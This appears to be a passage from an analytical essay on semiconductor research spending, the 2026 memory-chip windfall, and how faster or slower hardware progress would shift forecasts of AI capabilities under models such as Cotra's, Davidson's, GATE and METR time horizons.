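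The shift in research spending from Intel to Nvidia also changes what the money pays for, because Intel develops manufacturing processes as well as chips, while Nvidia only designs chips. Denser transistors, the most repeatable source of progress, depend on research at manufacturers and equipment makers. The manufacturer TSMC spent $6.4 billion on research in 2024, about half as much as Nvidia.

Equipment makers are doing well, though not nearly as well as memory makers. Their sales reached a record $48.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). In its mid-year forecast, SEMI expected annual sales to rise from $135 billion in 2025 to $229 billion in 2028, or 19% a year. If equipment makers keep spending the same share of their sales on research, funding for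 the work behind new process nodes will also grow 19% a year.

### Where the memory money goes

Memory makers will take in about $793 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. If they spent 6.7% of their sales on research in 2025, as SK Hynix did, they spent about $15 billion in total. Increasing that by half, which would be a very large expansion for any research department, would take another $8 billion. That is more than TSMC's entire research budget for 2024, but only 1% of the additional revenue.

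More of the extra revenue from chip sales goes to new factories than to research, but the share is still small. If equipment makers sell as much in the fourth quarter as they did in the third, their sales for the year will be about $175 billion, $40 billion more than in 2025. That increase includes equipment for every kind of chip, and it equals only 4% of the extra revenue. Companies also have to put up buildings, and they order machines long before delivery, so spending on factories will keep rising for a while.

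Most of the windfall is therefore profit. Aasholm put memory makers' gross margins at about 80% in April. On sales of $1.02 trillion, that would leave about $820 billion before research, administration and taxes, eight times what all chip companies spent on research in 2023.

So money no longer limits research at memory makers, which could fund any project they thought worthwhile and could staff. Their research could help AI a good deal, because memory bandwidth per dollar has improved far more slowly than arithmetic per dollar. But the windfall does not pay for better logic chips, except where memory and logic chips are made with the same machines.

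Aasholm worries that memory makers are neglecting customers outside AI, whom the industry would need if AI companies stopped buying. In April, he said that makers of PCs and mobile devices were getting a third less memory than a few quarters earlier.

### How long will the boom last?

Penn expects a downturn, "maybe this year, if not, next". Penn argues that average selling prices will "drop like a rock" when spending on data centres slows, and that the memory market will crash once new factories start producing. Chip sales usually fall by about 3% between the fourth quarter and the first, but in early 2026 they rose by 25%, which Future Horizons believes is the fastest quarterly growth ever recorded.

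Penn has been early before. *False dawn* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Penn said in May 2025 that the industry was still in a recession. Revenue has since more than doubled, but Penn was referring to unit sales, which were still weak in May 2026.

Another of Penn's arguments now looks weak. The more optimistic forecasts in the spring implied that chip sales would rise from 0.6% of the world economy to 1.5% by 2035, which Penn called unrealistic. If 0.6% is the figure for 2025 and the world economy grows by 5% a year in dollars, the WSTS forecast implies a share of 1.3% in 2026 and 1.8% in 2027. Chip sales may therefore pass 1.5% in 2027, eight years early. The share could still fall back, since high prices are behind the rise.

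TechInsights expects growth to stay high, guessing 15 to 25% a year through 2035. It attributes only part of the rise in prices to the shortage. While Moore's law held, chip companies passed nearly all of the gains from cheaper transistors on to their customers. TechInsights argues that they can now keep more of the gains, because Moore's law has ended and the largest cloud companies have become their main customers. If this is right, prices will stay high after the shortage. That would help chip companies' research budgets but hurt price-performance, since AI developers would pay the higher prices.

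Even if growth of this kind lasts, it could include a long slump. Sales that grow by an average of 15% a year from 2025 would reach $3.2 trillion in 2035. If the WSTS forecast is right, sales will reach four fifths of that amount by 2027 and could then grow by less than 3% a year and still reach $3.2 trillion in 2035. The consultancy Yole expects sales of only $2.4 trillion in 2031, with barely more silicon shipped than today (Chen, 2026, *Chip revenue heads to US$2.4 trillion on price, not volume, Yole says*). WSTS expects more than that in 2027, so both forecasts can be right only if sales fall between 2027 and 2031.

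Most other forecasts put the turning point a few years away. Gartner did not expect much relief from high memory prices before late 2027. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the memory shortage to ease in 2027 and the chip market to keep growing through 2028, then possibly fall in 2029 (Chiang, 2026). Gartner expects AI data centres to account for more than 53% of chip revenue by 2030, up from 36.5% in 2026, which would make the industry depend even more on a few big customers.

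The history of chip booms supports Penn's view of memory prices. TechInsights' *The Semiconductor Industry's Trillion-Dollar Milestone* (2026) notes that the industry last had three straight years of growth above 20% in 1993–1995. In 2002, sales were slightly lower than in 1995. If a shortage of about 5% can more than double the price of memory, a small surplus can presumably bring it down just as fast.

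But research spending may not crash when sales do. In 2019, memory sales fell by a third, while the industry's research spending fell by only 1%. Companies also have more room to maintain research spending this time. If it is $158 billion in 2026, sales could fall by half and research would still be no larger a share of sales than it was in 2023.

### What faster research could do for chips

The growth equation gives a rough estimate of how much a research boom speeds up progress. Suppose the number of transistors on a chip is growing by 23% a year, the rate the equation gives twenty years after growth in research effort halves. As before, λ = 1 and β = 0.2. The table compares three paths for research effort: the slow growth that chip companies probably had from 2000 to 2018, lasting growth of 15% a year, and a boom that ends after three years but isn't followed by cuts.

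| Years from now | Effort grows 2% a year | Effort grows 15% a year | 15% for three years, then no growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 21% | 31% | 31% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 27% |
| 10 | 19% | 50% | 21% |

If research effort grows by 15% a year, then after five years progress reaches 36% a year, about the historical pace of Moore's law. A chip would then have 4.4 times as many transistors as today, compared with 3.0 times if effort grew by only 2% a year. Even the short boom helps for most of a decade, because the extra researchers stay at work after hiring stops. If companies instead cut research back to its original level after three years, progress would fall to about 20% a year, slightly below where it started, because chips would have become harder to improve.

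These results are optimistic for several reasons. When research grows this fast, more of it is likely to be duplicated or badly organised. Setting λ = 0.75 to account for this, and lowering β to fit the historical data, reduces progress after five years from 36% to 33%. For research effort to grow 15% a year, spending must also grow faster than that, because pay rises too. The 50% in the last row is well above the 35% a year at which transistor counts grew from 1971 to 2014. The equation also leaves out physical limits, which could keep progress much lower.

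The equation also assumes that research improves chips immediately, but new manufacturing methods take seven years or more to reach production. Chip companies' research spending began to grow faster after 2018, so the benefits should be starting to appear in new process nodes about now. Most of the benefits of manufacturing research that companies start with 2026 profits will come after 2033, probably long after memory prices have come down.

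## How much does the argument change forecasts of AI capabilities?

As long as AI companies keep spending far more on computing each year, slower hardware progress delays AI by roughly a year per decade. If price-performance improved 1.2-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold, a dollar would buy about a fifth as much computing after ten years. Training compute that grows fourfold a year would make up that loss in a little over a year. But if spending levels off, better hardware becomes almost the only source of growth in computing, and the same slowdown nearly doubles the time each further gain takes.

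### What forecasting models assume about hardware

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, often called Bio Anchors, used the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much. Its median estimate for that date was 2050. Cotra projected hardware price-performance by extending a trend. According to Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), her forecast has price-performance doubling every 2.5 years until it reaches a maximum, regardless of how much chip companies spend on research.

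That is 32% a year, the same rate measured since the early 2010s. Cotra's assumption about spending was much less accurate. In the forecast, spending on the largest training run also doubles every 2.5 years at first, but actual training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Training compute therefore grows only 1.75-fold a year in the forecast, while Epoch AI measures fivefold growth. Hardware progress accounts for half of the forecast growth in training compute at first, and about 90% once spending growth slows to 3% a year.

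Davidson replaced the fixed trend with a growth model. As his summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, explains, hardware now responds to research spending, and also to AI systems that take over part of the research. The model adds up all the research spending so far, after inflation. Each time this total doubles, price-performance doubles 5.2 times. Davidson estimated that number from GPU prices and compared it with older data on computing in general. (The rates in this table are continuous, so 28% means a doubling every 2.5 years.)

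| Period | Growth in price-performance | Growth in total research so far | Doublings of price-performance per doubling of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| GPUs only, 2006–2022 | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

The table allows a rough test of the argument about slower research growth. If research had stayed as productive as it was before 2008, its slower growth alone would have lowered price-performance growth from 61% to 38% a year. The actual rate was 23%, so slower research growth explains about 60% of the drop. If research is instead assumed to have the lower productivity of the later period, its slower growth explains about 35%. Both estimates depend on the assumption that research drives progress, and both use very little data. Davidson had price-performance figures for only three years (1970, 2008 and 2018), which he took from an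 appendix to Cotra's report.

*GATE* also links hardware progress to research, but much more weakly. Its returns parameter of 0.14 means that doubling the $100 billion annual research budget raises the rate of progress by only 10%, from 27.5% to about 30% a year. The 0.14 comes from an estimate of 0.4 for how much extra human work helped to improve the chess program Stockfish, multiplied by 0.35 because extra money does not buy a proportional amount of extra work. Users can set the parameter anywhere from 0.0625 to 1, so the default is weak evidence of how strongly chip progress depends on money.

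With *GATE*'s default settings, research spending has to grow by about 15% a year to keep hardware progress at 27.5%. If spending grows more slowly, progress slows too, but very gradually. The model also caps price-performance at 100,000 times today's level, and progress slows as chips approach that cap.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) leaves out chip research. Its forecasters enter projections of the leading developer's compute and staff, and the model calculates how quickly AI takes over software research. In December 2025 they lowered the expected growth of both, which accounted for about one year of a five-year delay in their forecast of a superhuman programmer, from January 2027 to December 2031. Their earlier forecast drew on *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which estimated from supply-chain limits that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year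 until the end of 2027.

| Forecast | How hardware improves | Does research spending affect it? | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Doubles every 2.5 years, up to a limit | No | 2050 |
| Davidson | 5.2 doublings per doubling of total research | Yes | 2040 |
| *GATE* | Starts at 27.5% a year, up to a limit | Yes, weakly | 2034 |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Included in an assumed path for compute | No | 2031 |

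The dates refer to different milestones: transformative AI for Cotra, AI that can do essentially all cognitive work for Davidson and *GATE*, and a superhuman programmer in the last row. But Cotra, Davidson and *GATE* assume almost the same initial rate of hardware progress, and their dates still differ by as much as 16 years, so the gap must come mostly from other differences between them. With newer data, Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected.

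### What slower hardware progress costs

Suppose that price-performance improves 1.2-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold. After ten years, the same budget buys less computing by a factor of:

(1.4 / 1.2)^10 ≈ 4.7

The delay depends on how fast everything else grows. If training compute would have grown fourfold a year, it grows 3.4-fold instead, and developers need about 11 years and three months to reach the level they would have reached in ten years. The table gives the time for a thousandfold increase.

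| Growth in compute per year if hardware improves 1.4-fold | Years needed at 1.4-fold | Years needed at 1.2-fold | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 4.3 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| 4-fold | 5.0 | 5.6 | 7 months |
| 2-fold | 10 | 13 | nearly 3 years |
| 1.4-fold (flat spending) | 21 | 38 | 17 years |

A drop from 1.4-fold to 1.2-fold is also larger than slower research would be likely to cause within a decade. Under Davidson's assumptions, ten years of different research budgets give the following results, ignoring physical limits:

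| Research spending after inflation | Growth in price-performance after ten years | Total gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 5.4% a year | 28% | 16-fold |
| Grows 4% a year | 25% | 14-fold |
| Stops growing | 18% | 9-fold |
| Grows 17% a year | 63% | about 100-fold |

Davidson estimates that research spending actually grew about 4% a year in 2000–2020. If training compute grows fourfold a year, another decade of 4% growth instead of 5.4% would cause a delay of about six weeks. Even if research spending stopped growing, the delay would be about five months, or about two months with *GATE*'s weaker link between research and progress.

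Forecasters also risk counting the slowdown twice. Chip companies' research had already been growing slowly for years when researchers measured the price-performance of AI chips, so a forecast that extends that trend already includes most of the slowdown's effect so far. Lowering the forecast again because research slowed after 2000 would be a mistake, except to account for effects that have yet to reach production.

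The measured trend could be wrong for other reasons. A rate of 1.4-fold is near the lower end of Epoch AI's range for growth since 2023, but part of that growth came from falling markups. A forecaster who expects markups to stop falling has a good reason to choose a lower rate, whatever happens to research.

### What if spending on AI levels off?

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, worked through the case in which hardware matters most. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing power, which means growth of 3.55-fold a year. Most of that growth came from higher spending, as the cost of the largest training systems, including buildings and networks, was rising 2.35-fold a year.

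On that trend, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thought no one would pay unless AI had become far more capable by then. If spending stops growing after 2028, compute will grow only as fast as price-performance improves. The largest systems would have become about 2,000 times as powerful from 2022 to 2028, but with price-performance improving 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

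In the comments, another participant estimated a milder slowdown from chip production instead of spending. If factories made 1.3 times as much silicon for AI each year and each square millimetre did 1.2 times as much work, compute would grow about 1.55-fold a year. Nesov got the same figure by assuming that spending would grow 10% a year as the largest companies slowly got richer, and moved the date to 2045. With hardware progress of 1.2-fold a year and the same growth in spending, the date would be about 2055.

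Nesov did not particularly expect this future, which would happen only if AI had no transformative commercial success by about 2029. Developers have also trained single models with less compute than Nesov's calculation allowed. The Abilene site could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than four times the highest estimate of training compute for any model released by late 2026.

### Would hardware progress stop as well?

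In a reply to Nesov, the writer Benjamin Todd questioned the assumption that price-performance would keep improving 1.4-fold a year. He argued that these gains depend on exponentially growing research. In his view, if spending on chips stops growing, Nvidia and other companies will stop raising their research budgets, and gains in hardware efficiency should "drop to near zero". This applies the argument about slower research to the future, and much of it is sound. AI companies have become the main source of new money for chips, so a plateau in their spending could well cause research spending to plateau too.

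The growth models predict a gradual slowdown rather than a sudden stop, because existing researchers keep making discoveries even if nobody hires more of them. If research effort stays constant for ten years, annual progress falls from 35% to 21% in the growth equation fitted to Moore's law, from 28% to 18% in Davidson's version, and from 28% to 23% in *GATE*, or to 19% with its ceiling.

Hardware progress would fall close to zero within a few years only if companies dismissed most of their researchers, and perhaps not even then. In Davidson's model, a 90% cut in research budgets would reduce hardware progress by 90%, to about 3% a year. In *GATE*, where spending has little effect on progress, it would still be about 20% a year. That seems too optimistic after such a large cut, and it shows how much the result depends on a parameter borrowed from chess software.

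Todd's objection matters more over the long periods in Nesov's forecast. At a constant 28% a year, a 2,000-fold gain takes 27 years. If research stops growing, the same gain takes about 37 years in *GATE* (leaving out the ceiling) and 61 in Davidson's model. So if chip spending and research both stay flat from 2028, the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive between about 2065 and 2090, instead of 2050.

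Nesov replied that advances in chipmaking take many years, so the research boom of 2022–2030 had not yet had time to improve chips. The delayed gains could keep progress going through much of the 2030s even if budgets stopped growing in 2029. Todd also conceded that phones and other products might pay for enough research to keep transistors improving. Research spending can also grow while chip sales stay flat, because companies can spend a larger share of their revenue on it. If research has fallen to around 9% of sales, they have room to do so.

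Another participant expected Nvidia's profit margin to shrink, making computing up to four times cheaper. Nesov answered that the margin was only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre. Removing it entirely would let each dollar buy only 1.33 times as much computing, which is equivalent to about ten months of progress at 1.4-fold a year.

### Longer waits for bigger data centres

Spending could slow before investors lose interest, because larger projects take longer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing the model. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands within about six months. A data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips takes one to two years, and a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five.

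Nobody knows how much money a model with a thousand times the compute would earn, so investors prefer to pay for a smaller increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next one. As each step takes longer, they learn the results later. At the growth rate of the time, 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Allowing for the longer waits, Epoch AI expected it to reach that level around 2035.

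A five-year delay is several times longer than the delay caused by hardware progress slowing from 1.4-fold to 1.2-fold a year over a decade of fast growth. But better chips also shorten the wait, because a developer gets more computing from a project of the same size. If the construction of ever larger data centres falls behind, improvements in price-performance will account for more of the remaining growth in computing.

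The size of the effect is a guess. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects usually take one to two years. Epoch AI notes that developers can keep training compute growing fivefold for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training. Spending on compute shows little sign of the expected slowdown so far, since a more recent estimate is that OpenAI's is growing threefold a year. Epoch AI's report *AI 2030* argued that computing power can keep growing exponentially until 2030, and named changes such as a loss of investor confidence as the most credible reasons it might not.

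### From compute to capabilities

These delays are all in compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts them into delays in what AI can do, using a measure from the evaluation group METR called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

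Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, E is the compute that developers use for experiments, and A measures how much the algorithms get out of each operation. F can be any smooth function. The second equation is the same as the one for chip research, but with experiments in place of researchers. If E grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of E, so the growth of both A and C depends on growth in compute. Since time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the growth rate of the time horizon has to be proportional to that of compute, so halving one halves the other.

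Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each containing models of different sizes trained with the same methods. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in roughly straight lines of similar slope, but flattened a little for the largest models. The researchers do not consider this evidence decisive because it covers only two families.

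They then used OpenAI's forecast of its spending on compute up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, AI would complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because models reach that standard later and more of the progress happens after the slowdown.

These forecasts do not include slower hardware progress, because they assume that price-performance keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In OpenAI's data, compute and time horizons both grew about 3.3-fold a year. In the model, if price-performance improved 1.2-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold and spending kept growing as before, the time horizon would double every eight months instead of seven. If spending stayed flat, it would double about every two years with 1.4-fold improvement and about every four years with 1.2-fold.

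Evidence from the past two years fits the model less well. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a doubling time of about four months since 2024, when developers began using much more reinforcement learning. Compute growth did not speed up to match. One of its forecasters suspects the gain was temporary, because developers cannot keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly once it takes up most of their training compute.

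### Better algorithms

Better algorithms can raise capabilities without more compute. Studies cited in *GATE* find that the compute needed to train a model to a given level halves every nine to 16 months, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.7 to 2.5 each year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a factor of 3.5. Forecasters multiply this gain by actual compute to get effective compute, the amount needed to match the same capabilities with older methods.

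With flat spending and algorithms that improve 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 3.5-fold a year if hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, and threefold if it improves 1.2-fold. A thousandfold increase then takes 5.5 or 6.3 years, compared with 21 or 38 years from hardware progress alone. By this calculation, slower hardware progress would hardly matter even if an AI bust stopped spending from growing.

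But algorithms probably would not keep improving at that pace if compute grew much more slowly, because researchers need compute to test ideas. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, when compute growth slows, algorithmic progress eventually slows in proportion. They left out research labour for simplicity, so their model rules out AI systems that improve algorithms rapidly on a fixed number of chips. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* allows for this, and in most of its simulations software provides most of the progress towards human-level AI.

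A slowdown in compute would also take time to affect AI capabilities. One commenter on Nesov's post guessed that if developers stopped adding both compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half. If so, a compute slowdown by 2029 would become obvious in capabilities only around 2031 or 2032.

### Two pessimistic forecasts from 2023

Sarah Constantin's memory-limited scenario from 2023, in which AI hardware can improve only as fast as memory can supply data, has not described AI training well since then, though memory is still a weak point. The concern was reasonable at the time, since Nvidia's H100 offered less memory bandwidth per dollar than the much older P100. But the generation after the H100 more than doubled both bandwidth and arithmetic per dollar.

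Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made a much stronger claim in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They multiplied the probabilities of ten necessary events and got 0.4%. For the two events that concern hardware, they gave a 16% chance that running an AI equivalent to a human worker would cost less than $25 an hour, and a 46% chance that the world would expand chip and power production enough.

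Both estimates now look too low. Since 2023, the price-performance of AI chips has improved by more than 41% a year, the rate at which it would double every two years, and sales of AI computing power have also grown quickly. But the forecast covers two decades and its deadline is still 17 years away, so a few years of fast growth do not refute it.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of running costs also depended on more than chip prices. Davidson calculated that renting enough A100 chips to match a common estimate of the human brain's computing power would cost about $10 an hour. If an AI worker needed only that much computing, it would already have cost less than $25 an hour to run when they made their estimate. They must have expected human-level AI to need considerably more.

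Their estimate for transformative AI by 2043 was low mainly because they doubted that researchers would develop the necessary algorithms and robots, and thought regulation or war might interfere. Even if both hardware events were certain, the estimate would rise only from 0.4% to about 5%.

### Could AI speed up chip research?

Slower growth in research budgets would matter less if AI did some of the research. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that AI able to do 20% of the work in AI research and development, including hardware, would speed it up about 1.3-fold, and AI able to do 40% would speed it up about 1.8-fold.

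The effect on chips again depends on how much additional research helps. If progress is proportional to research, a 1.8-fold increase in research raises growth in price-performance from 28% to 50% a year. With *GATE*'s default parameter of 0.14, growth rises only to 30%. But *GATE* uses a value this low partly because money takes time to turn into useful human work, and AI systems would supply the work directly. Without that adjustment, the parameter is 0.4 and growth rises to about 35%.

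Davidson also expects AI's economic value to attract much more money for chip research. Spending could grow by about 17% a year after adjusting for inflation, judging from earlier research booms and companies such as ASML, whose research budget grew at that rate from 2016 to 2021. If this continued long enough, price-performance would double every nine months. The largest chip companies raised their research spending by 17% in 2024, before adjusting for inflation, but Davidson's forecast would require them to keep doing so for many years.

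There are several reasons to expect less. Davidson points out that new researchers may take years to become useful in chipmaking, and that many people working at once often duplicate each other's work. Tasks that AI cannot do would hold up the rest. Engineers have to build and test new manufacturing equipment, which takes time even if AI designs it quickly. Chips may also approach physical limits before AI can do much of the research.

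The delay should be shorter for chip design than for manufacturing. Nvidia releases a major new generation about every two years, while new manufacturing methods take seven years or more to reach production. AI could therefore improve how chips are laid out or handle data well before it makes transistors smaller. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* does not include such gains, but one of its forecasters thinks even a year of AI-driven hardware research and production might make a substantial difference. Partly for that reason, the forecaster raised their estimate of the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under three years from 43% to 60%.
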